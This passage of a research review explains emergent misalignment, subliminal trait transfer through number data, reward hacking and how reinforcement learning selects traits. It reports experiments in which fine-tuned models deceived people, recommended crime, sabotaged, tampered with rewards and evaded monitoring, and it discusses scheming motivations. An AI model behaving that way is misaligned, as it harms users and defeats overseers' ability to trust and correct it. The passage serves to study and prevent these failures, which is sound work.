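1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
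3. Fine-tune a "student" model on these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, sometimes with enthusiasm ("Purrfect! Cats, of course!").

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start from weights w₀ and that the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount δ. Let g be the gradient of some output, such as the score of a particular number, with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · δ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

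Δw = η(g · δ)g

and the part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

Δw · δ = η(g · δ)²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and the teacher's other habits may come along. If the student started from different weights, the same direction would mean something different in each network and the argument would fail. It applies only loosely to the cat experiment, where an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour and its weights stayed the same.

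Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex the addition can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

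The student's shift towards the teacher's preference also depended on the prompt. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After rank-32 training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and 12.9% when the test had no opening instruction. Switching off the trained addition to the model only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

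These results make subliminal learning a less alarming explanation of traits in ordinary models, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues saw it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Because the effect depends on the prompt, a developer who tests the student with a different opening instruction could miss a trait that users would encounter.

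Inspecting data by eye, or with a filter for harmful content, therefore cannot show that the data is safe. Nief and colleagues cite work showing that the signal lies in the tokens where the teacher and student models would have chosen differently, and that leaving those tokens out of training eliminates the effect. But finding those tokens requires the models as well as the text.

A record of which model wrote each example is a useful substitute. Much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from models with different starting weights. Hidden transfer from that data seems unlikely, because it depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, but the student could still copy visible habits. A company has more reason to check a teacher's traits before using its data when the teacher and the new model are built from the same base.

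## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

In emergent misalignment, an expert can find the flaw in the training data, such as insecure code, whereas in subliminal learning a reader would find nothing wrong. A model trained on the flawed data also behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. Gradient tracing can identify some of the examples responsible, but it doesn't explain why they affect behaviour so broadly. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, so it is a useful test of whether they can explain what training does.

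### The insecure code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

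Two controls narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. A model trained on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not become misaligned either. The misalignment depended on the assistant giving users insecure code they had not asked for.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known result, in which about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a fairer estimate of how common the behaviour was.

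Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each kind. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

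The OpenAI team got the same effect from reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Fine-tuning on another model's bad answers might also pass on that model's malicious tone, but a grader gives only a number, so o3-mini's malicious tone must have come from something it had already learned.

### Learning to cheat

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but reward hacking can arise by accident whenever a grader has a weakness. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking in 2025. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's news article *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The article reports that the model learned to cheat and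 also began to deceive people, commit sabotage and cooperate with imagined criminals.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models began to cheat and did not rise in runs where models never learned to cheat, which supports a link between cheating and misalignment.

Other experiments found narrower effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it deceived people and undermined oversight more often. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew were easy to cheat. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But they found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It appeared to seek reward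 only in the task at hand.

These models differ from one that recommends bank robbery. An assistant that secretly writes flawed code harms the user and gains nothing, as a malicious character would. Cheating a grader is also consistent with simply pursuing a high score, so training on it may lead a model to other ways of getting one without making it hostile. The pretrained model's hints about manipulating rewards may also have affected what it learned from cheating. No single experiment has varied all these conditions separately.

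### Strengthening a persona

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity while it processed pretraining text.
2. They gave the same 44 prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased.
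3. They took 1,000 of the features that had increased most and added each one to the original model's activity, to see which produced misaligned answers. They also subtracted features from the misaligned models, to see which restored good behaviour.
4. They read the texts that activated the most effective features.

Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted persona. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

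One explanation is that a character who gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by strengthening that character, which also strengthens the character's other habits. Consistent with this, some of the o3-mini models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The persona selection model extends this idea to all of post-training.

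Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made no more than 35% of answers misaligned in any model. Subtracting a feature from misaligned versions of the smaller Gemma 2 cut the rate to about 1%. Features picked at random from those with the largest changes almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

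These experiments show that such features can cause or suppress misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through them. The features whose activity rose most were no better at producing misalignment than the others. In two of the models, the feature that produced the most misalignment did not reliably remove it. Interfering during training is a better test. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method that blocks selected features during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tried.

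Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the source of the features. The documents that activated the features most included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording could explain the difference.

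In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers from a chemistry question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so human-written data can have this effect. The most upvoted answers also caused some, so part of what these tests detect may come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the quality of the answers. This is why these experiments need a control such as fine-tuning on secure code.

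### Why a general change may be easier to learn

The persona explanation leaves open why the model learns to give bad advice in general rather than only about cars. As with the coin agent, both rules fit the training data, and the model learns whichever is easier.

A small example shows how the general rule could win. Let g be how far training has moved a model towards bad advice on every subject, and n how far it has moved towards bad advice on cars alone. Suppose that the probability of bad car advice depends on

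s = 3g + n

because the model already has a strong general tendency that training can use and only a weak one specific to cars. The gradient for g is then three times the gradient for n, so g moves three times as far. If fitting the data requires s = 10, training from zero ends at g = 3 and n = 1, a distance of √10, or about 3.2. The purely narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 10, has exactly the same loss but is a distance of 10 away. Nothing in the data discourages g, because no example shows good advice on another subject.

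Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 study that supports this for real models. In it, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the learning rate. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, and in some runs they repeatedly raised and lowered the rate so that the weights might settle elsewhere. They looked for a run with both a lower loss and better alignment than another. The largest differences shrank as they tested more outputs, so those differences were probably mostly due to chance. This is weaker evidence than Soligo and colleagues' result, because every schedule reduced the same loss and nothing in the training favoured the narrow solution.

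The two explanations are compatible. The general solution may be a persona, and training may find it because it is easy to strengthen.

### Does the model lose its safety training?

Fine-tuning could also weaken the effects of earlier safety training, leaving the model closer to its pretrained state. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned before fine-tuning deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). They acknowledge that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

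OpenAI's experiments count against this as a complete explanation. When the team repeated its tests on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, that version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, though it had no such training to lose. Misaligned models also don't simply return to their pretrained state. Zhang and colleagues compared scores question by question and found that misaligned models usually differed significantly from the pretrained model, with an average correlation of only about 0.3.

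### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the insecure code result in GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds. They tested models by having them complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. They counted an open model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

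GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both seeds, and three more did so with one. The two models that became misaligned with both seeds each had more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67), although this calculation includes an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has not published.

For each of the seven misaligned runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from its secure counterpart. They then measured how much of the skill of writing insecure code the model had learned by that point.

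| Model and seed | Skill learned by the last safe step | Last safe step, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 100) | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 200) | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 200) | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 100) | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (seed 200) | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base (seed 200) | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (seed 200) | 98.5% | 36 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases, a developer could have stopped early, avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. But the safe stopping step ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it halved when the seed changed, so a developer would have to test checkpoints during each run rather than rely on a fixed stopping point. A real difference could also exist at a checkpoint without being statistically significant.

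Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. Stopping training early did not prevent this in any model while keeping 90% of the skill. This is probably because reckless medical advice is already close to what the misalignment test measures, since many of the test's prompts concern harm and safety. Some of the measured misalignment may be the trained task appearing in the test.

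OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

### Does misalignment track the loss?

Zhang and colleagues found that, in most of their runs, misalignment grew roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training loss. But Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between alignment and progress on the task.

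Both findings can be right, because skill and loss are different measures. Suppose a model raises the probability of the trained answer from 95% to 99%. Its success at the task barely changes, but the loss falls fivefold, from 0.051 to 0.010. If misalignment grows as the loss falls, it would keep growing after the skill had levelled off, and so would appear to arrive late. This would not explain everything, since misalignment in one DeepSeek run rose sharply after step 8. The two groups also mostly used different models and data, so testing this explanation would require measuring skill, loss and misalignment in the same runs.

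If Zhang and colleagues are right, early stopping only ends training before the general solution has grown strong enough to matter, rather than leading the model to a narrow one.

An abrupt internal change would have given developers a clearer signal to stop. Earlier researchers had reported that, when they fine-tuned a model by training a very small set of added weights, the direction in which those weights were moving turned suddenly around the time misalignment appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first round of training, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment and did not return in later rounds.

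The toxic persona feature may give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already more active when 5% was bad. However, the researchers had chosen the feature because it was active in models they already knew to be misaligned.

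### How easily the change reverses

Further fine-tuning on good examples can apparently reverse misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code. Training on another subject seems to suppress the general behaviour without fully reversing what the model learned.

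Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster reversal. They trained their model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples realigned it, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

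The result comes from one model and mainly one dataset. It does not necessarily undermine OpenAI's finding, since secure code and health advice are very different kinds of text and both reduced misalignment in GPT-4o. But it does show that recovery can depend on a property of the data unrelated to safety, and it weakens the claim that recovery makes a model resistant to later misalignment.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repairs survive further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples often left the bad behaviour easy to bring back. The paper's alternative uses reinforcement learning that sometimes starts the model partway through one of its old harmful answers and rewards it for recovering. For models misaligned by insecure code, this repair held up substantially better when they were trained on the bad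 data again. But when one smaller model had learned to cheat only in response to a specific cue, fine-tuning on good answers to that cue lasted longer under heavy retraining.

### Asking for the flaw during training

The security class control suggests another approach, called inoculation prompting. If training on insecure code does little wider damage when the user has asked for it, a developer who cannot remove flawed examples could add a request for the flaw to each training prompt, then leave the request out when people use the model. For example, if the dataset contains programs that pass one test but fail on most other inputs, the added instruction would ask for programs like that.

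Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3% in an experiment by Tan and colleagues. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models still learned to cheat but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's experiments also found that strict instructions not to cheat could make misalignment worse, presumably because a model that cheats anyway is then learning to disobey.

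Researchers disagree about why inoculation works. The original idea was that a model that cheats on request is obeying, so it still learns to follow instructions. A member of one of the original projects, commenting on *Inoculation prompting*, now thinks that the request makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training has no tendency to strengthen a cheating persona. For example, in the toy model with two possible next tokens, if the model gives the flawed answer a probability of 0.02 without the request, the gradient is −0.98. If the request raises the probability to 0.6, the gradient is only −0.4, and the weights change less.

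*Shallow Beliefs* provides some evidence against the original idea. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that cheating is compatible with being aligned. The model defended this belief in debate and approved of its own cheating, but the training did not protect it from becoming misaligned. The request apparently has an effect that a general belief does not, though a belief taught through documents may be too weak to guide what the model learns.

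Part of the effect may not depend on what the prompt asks for. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Riché and Warncke suggesting that any fixed prompt used throughout training can tie the new behaviour to that prompt. The preference for wolves in subliminal learning similarly depended on the opening instruction.

Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened this protection, and later work on reinforcement learning found only partial protection against reward hacking. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, simple requests that had worked on crude forms of cheating failed on more realistic ones, such as a half-hearted solution with extra code to pass particular tests. Only prompts close to the one used to generate the data prevented misalignment. A developer who doesn't know exactly how a model will cheat may therefore be unable to write a request that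 works.

The behaviour also remains in the model, and a prompt that resembles the training request can bring it back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that this happened in experiments even when the new prompt meant the opposite of the training request. One proposed remedy is to add a password to the request during training, so that the developer can block the password once people start using the model.

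## How reinforcement learning makes a trait more or less common

Inoculation prompting tries to limit the damage from a habit that training rewards, but developers would rather know beforehand which habits a reward will make more common. They can calculate this for one small update in reinforcement learning. A trait becomes more common if attempts that show it receive a higher average reward than attempts overall, and the size of the change depends on the covariance between the trait and the reward.

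### The effect of one update

Suppose that a model's possible attempts at a prompt have probabilities p_i and rewards r_i. Let z_i be 1 if attempt i shows the trait and 0 if it does not, so the trait rate is q = Σ p_i z_i. An idealised update multiplies each probability by an exponential of the reward, then rescales them all so that they add up to 1:

p_i′ = p_i e^(ηr_i) / Σ_j p_j e^(ηr_j)

Here η is the step size. This is the best possible update for an objective that counts average reward and subtracts a penalty for departing from the previous probabilities, which many reinforcement learning methods use in some form. When η is small, e^(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, and the new probability is about

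p_i′ ≈ p_i [1 + η(r_i − r̄)]

where r̄ is the mean reward. The difference r_i − r̄ is the advantage that Olmo 3's training also uses. Multiplying by z_i and adding up over all attempts gives the change in the trait rate:

q′ − q ≈ η Σ p_i z_i (r_i − r̄) = η Cov(z, r)

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is

Cov(z, r) = q(1 − q) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

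Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its attempts, and the mean reward is 0.7 with flattery and 0.5 without. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032, so a step of size 1 should raise the rate of flattery by about 3.2 percentage points.

If the reward depends only on whether the attempt flatters, the exact change is also easy to calculate. Each step multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.2, or about 1.22. One step raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.305, a rate of 23.4%. Ten steps raise them to 0.25 × e², or 1.85, a rate of 65%. Adding 3.2 points ten times would give only 52%, which is too low because the factor q(1 − q) grows as the rate approaches one half.

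The condition about the reward matters a great deal. Suppose instead that every attempt either succeeds and earns 1 or fails and earns 0, and that 70% of flattering attempts succeed compared with 50% of the others. The covariance is still 0.032, but ten steps raise the rate of flattery only to about 26%. The updates favour successful attempts of both kinds, so before long nearly every attempt succeeds and flattery no longer brings any advantage. The first step looks almost the same in both cases, and a developer cannot use the covariance at the start of training to predict which one will occur.

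The calculation also has to compare attempts at the same prompt, because the model does not choose its prompts. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and a model apologises in 30% of attempts at hard prompts and 5% of attempts at easy ones. The mean reward is 0.4 on the hard prompts and 0.9 on the easy ones. If apologising makes no difference to the reward on any given prompt, the covariance within each prompt is zero and this update leaves the rate of apologies unchanged. The covariance over all attempts is still −0.031, so someone reading the training logs might wrongly conclude that training was about to remove the apologies.

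### The Price equation

Biologists have used nearly the same formula since 1970, when George Price published a general equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If w is an individual's number of offspring, z is its trait and Δz is the difference between its offspring's trait and its own, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term is selection. If taller plants leave more seedlings, the average height of the next generation rises. The second term is transmission, which covers cases where offspring differ from their parents, for example because a drought stunts all the seedlings.

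In the idealised update, e^(ηr) corresponds to the number of offspring. The update changes each attempt's probability but not its content, so the second term is zero. In the flattery example where reward depends only on the trait, the first term is 0.0584/1.7217, or 0.0339, which matches the rise from 20% to 23.4%. For small steps, the first term is approximately η Cov(z, r).

In real training, a language model writes new attempts after its weights have changed instead of copying its old ones, so no new attempt has an identifiable parent. In practice, the second term is therefore whatever change in the trait rate the covariance does not account for.

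The Price equation is true of any population by definition, but it cannot predict much alone. It does not explain why flattery earns more reward, and the covariance between a trait and reward, measured today, forecasts only the next step. The equation is useful for separating direct selection from other causes of change. If a trait becomes more common while its covariance with reward stays near zero, something other than direct selection must have raised its rate.

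### Traits the model never tries

When q is zero, q(1 − q) is also zero, so no reward can make the trait more common. Very rare traits have a similar problem, because the grader cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes. For example, if a trick appears in one attempt in a million and earns 0.5 more than other attempts, then according to the formula it should reach half of all attempts after about 28 steps of size 1. But a run that makes 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts per step has only about an 11% chance of producing the trick even once in 28 steps.

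Current models probably behave as they do partly because of what they happened to try during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay about what training selects for, suggests that many models finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point from behaviour to motivations, by which it mostly means internal features through which the model's input affects the words it produces. If a model never solves a task out of concern for the user, the reward cannot strengthen that concern. A developer could therefore change which traits are strengthened by changing what the model tries, without changing the grader.

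The starting point matters even more under plain gradient updates than under the exponential formula. If each attempt had its own adjustable score, a plain gradient step would change that score by ηp_i(r_i − r̄), so for the same reward, a more common attempt's score would change more. Suppose two good answers each earn 1 and have probabilities of 30% and 10%, while everything else earns 0. The exponential update keeps their ratio at three to one, but the plain gradient step raises the first answer's score three times as much, so its lead grows even though both earn the same reward. The research group Geodesic studies such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* as one reason to care about a model's traits before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

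### Traits that come along with rewarded ones

A trait can covary with reward without causing it. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with a careful plan, and these earn an average reward of 0.9, while the rest earn 0.5. The grader gives no credit for praising the user's question, but 30% of the attempts with a plan open with such praise, compared with 10% of the others. The covariance between praise and reward is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.02. Because it is positive, praise rises from its initial 20%.

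Biologists call this hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. In the example, praise levels off at 30% once every attempt includes a plan. In a real network, the connection between planning and praise could grow stronger or weaker during training.

Developers can test for hitchhiking by removing the praise from a sample of answers, leaving everything else unchanged, and grading them again. If the scores stay the same, penalising praise directly should remove it without harming the plans. The penalty might still make the plans worse if the parts of the network that produce them overlap heavily with those that produce the praise.

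### Changes outside the training tasks

The covariance applies to the prompts used in training, but people care about behaviour on other inputs too. Every attempt depends on the same weights, so an update on coding tasks can change how the model gives medical advice. A plain gradient step that raises the average reward r̄ changes the trait rate on any other set of inputs by approximately

Δq_other ≈ η ∇q_other · ∇r̄

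How a training step changes a trait on new inputs depends on the dot product of two lists of slopes, or gradients. One list shows how each weight affects the trait on those inputs, and the other shows how each weight affects the reward in training. If the weight changes that increase the reward also increase the trait overall, the trait rises in a setting that the grader never saw. This is one way to describe what happened when models that learned to cheat on code also began to deceive people. The formula is general, but using it requires gradients from the actual network, which change at every step.

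### The behavioral selection model

The calculations so far concern traits that a researcher can score on an output. *The behavioral selection model* applies the same reasoning to "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI model that influence its behaviour. A pattern is fit if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen the pattern. By its own account, the essay mostly repackages existing ideas, but its arrangement of them makes competing predictions easier to compare.

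One way to predict which motivations reinforcement learning will favour is to draw a causal graph. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns, including motivations, still influence the agent once people are using it. That influence has further effects, such as giving the agent more power or more of something it wants. To judge a possible motivation, one finds its target on the graph and asks whether pursuing that target would also cause training to select the motivation.

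Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible on this graph:

| Motivation | Why training would strengthen it | Expected behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or selection itself | The target is a direct cause of being selected, or close to one | Probably continues to follow local incentives like those in training |
| Scheming | The target is something that influence after training would help to bring about, such as long-term power | Tries to gain power |
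| A mixture of narrow drives | Each drive pays off in the tasks where it is active | Depends on the drives, and may look much like training |

Reinforcement learning favours other motivations only in some circumstances. An agent that wants a high number in its log files will earn high reward if the easiest way to get that number is to pass the tests. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, it will spend effort on edits that do nothing to reinforce its motivation.

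Reinforcement learning may not favour the motivation that developers intended. If they want an agent that follows instructions, but ignoring an instruction sometimes earns a higher reward, training pushes the agent away from following instructions. Inoculation prompting is one way to reduce this conflict.

### Priors over motivations

All three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward, so fitness alone does not determine which one a model develops. The essay's second component is "implicit priors", meaning everything else that makes one pattern more likely than another. Pretraining is one source of these priors, because models stay fairly close to the behaviour they learned there. Simplicity may favour a general aim over hundreds of special-purpose drives, while speed may favour the drives, since an agent can follow a habit without working out how it will affect selection. There are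 also many more possible long-term goals that lead to scheming than ways to seek reward, which some people take as a reason to expect scheming.

The essay compares this with Bayesian inference. In the idealised update the comparison is exact. If two patterns earn steady rewards R_A and R_B, then after n steps

odds of A against B = initial odds × e^(ηn(R_A − R_B))

When two motivations earn equal rewards, their odds stay where they started. Suppose the intended motivation starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking but earns a reward of 0.95, while reward-seeking earns 1. Reward-seeking would catch up after about 138 steps of size 1. A shorter run would end with the intended motivation still more common, even though it earns less reward.

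Nobody knows the real numbers. The arguments about priors conflict, and the essay gives no way to weigh simplicity against speed. Someone who expects scheming and someone who expects a collection of harmless habits can therefore both accept the causal graph. The model helps them find where they disagree, but it does not yet settle the question.

Developers also select between models. They test models outside training and may discard or retrain those that do badly. This selection can work against a model that seeks only reward. For example, developers could credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motive, while a model whose goal was lasting influence would refuse. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of selection with the mathematics of evolving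 populations. It treats training recipes as the individuals and examines how their traits change when some become the basis for later recipes.

Readers of *The behavioral selection model* raised two further problems. The model does not cover reflection, in which an AI system thinks about its own motives. One reader thought reflection would be among the main influences on the motives of powerful systems. Another pointed out that the line between training and use disappears if a system keeps learning after release.

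### Trait Selection Decomposition

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to make such arguments quantitative. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

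If developers could measure which pressure is increasing reward-seeking, they could act on that pressure instead of trying many possible repairs. These measurements would also give people a common basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments about what training selects for.

It is easier to explain a past change with this kind of decomposition than to predict a future one. Both versions of the flattery example had the same covariance, but one ended at 26% and the other at 65%. To predict the outcome, a researcher would also need to predict how the pressures change as the model gets better at its tasks.

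### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* models one way in which the pressures might change. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, the expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where s is the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts and l the average reward of the rest. The post calls l the "local skill", because it comes from habits that suit one task and may be no help with others. Both s and l improve with practice, and each improves faster the more attempts use it.

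On a single task, the outcome depends on whether reward-seeking spreads before the local skill catches up. Reward-seeking may start with an advantage, for instance because thinking about the grader helps the model guess what an unclear task requires. But reward-seeking attempts are rare at first, so the model mostly practises the local skill, which may close the gap. Under the exponential update, how fast the gap closes can make a large difference. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of attempts and initially earns 0.4 more reward than the local skill. If the gap shrinks by 5% per step, reward-seeking ends up in about 97% of attempts. If the gap shrinks by 20% per step, reward-seeking ends up in only about 7%.

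Training on more varied tasks can change which trait becomes most common. A habit of asking what the grader wants could carry over from one task to another, while knowledge of one code library's quirks would not. Each new task then strengthens the general habit across all tasks but adds little to the skills specific to other tasks. In the toy model, even a very rare habit of reward-seeking can become dominant if there are enough different tasks. On logarithmic scales, the boundary in the post's plot of tasks needed against starting probability is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor.

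The result held in a less uniform simulation with up to 10,000 tasks, where tasks differed in difficulty and learning transferred more between similar tasks. This version also assumed that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. Each simulation was scaled to put the thresholds in a convenient range, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, not the number of tasks.

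The model makes other strong assumptions, including that getting better at a task without thinking about the reward does not help an AI when it does think about the reward. If practice did carry over this way, reward-seeking would become dominant more easily. One reader objected that the model includes no penalty for maintaining a skill, and that reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it only works on top of local skills.

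Task diversity could explain why reward-seeking rose in o3 but vigji found no such rise in Olmo 3, if OpenAI's commercial run covered a wider range of tasks. But the two runs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test this. *Physics of RL* describes existing runs as hopelessly hard to analyse and proposes building small models in which researchers control the relevant quantities. They would first fine-tune a model to sometimes reason about reward. They would then train it on single tasks, to measure how fast each skill improves and how well it transfers, and finally on groups of tasks. If the hypothesis is right, reward-seeking should take over from a weaker starting habit when the group of tasks is larger.

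### Rewarding good traits on purpose

If selection on one kind of task can spread a bad trait, it might also spread a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each set in one of these areas and designed to make one of the traits difficult to show.

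In one of these, a user wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visitor arrives in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The grading criteria for this conversation favour the least risky plan that would work, with clear conditions for abandoning it. Refusing outright or simply updating all the robots would not meet them.

The researchers trained one model on data made up of 5% these conversations and 95% a standard reinforcement learning mixture. They trained a baseline from the same starting model with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard mixture. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored an average of 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

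That improvement is unsurprising, since training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured. So the researchers ran 53 other evaluations, on topics such as deception, reward hacking and mental health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

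A second experiment tested whether the improvement extended to subjects not covered by the extra training data. This time, the extra 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. On impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model cheats, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. On a general misalignment test, the improvement from 0.840 to 0.877 could easily have been due to chance. In the reverse experiment, a model whose extra data left out health and science improved on health and mental health evaluations.

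### Was it the conversations or the reward?

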